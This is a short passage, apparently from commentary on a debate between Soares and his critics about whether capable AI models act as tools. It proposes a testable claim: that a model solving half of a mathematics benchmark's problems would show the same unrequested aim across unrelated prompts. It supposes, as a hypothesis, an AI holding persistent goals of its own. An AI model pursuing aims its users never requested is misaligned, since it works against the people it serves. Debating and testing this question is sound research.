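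Both sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a threshold and a measurement. One of Soares's critics has suggested, as part of a definition, that a tool has no preferences about the outside world that persist regardless of the prompt. A refutable claim might then be that any model that can solve half of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős within the benchmark's budget will show the same unrequested aim under many unrelated prompts. A model that reached the threshold without showing such an aim would refute the claim.
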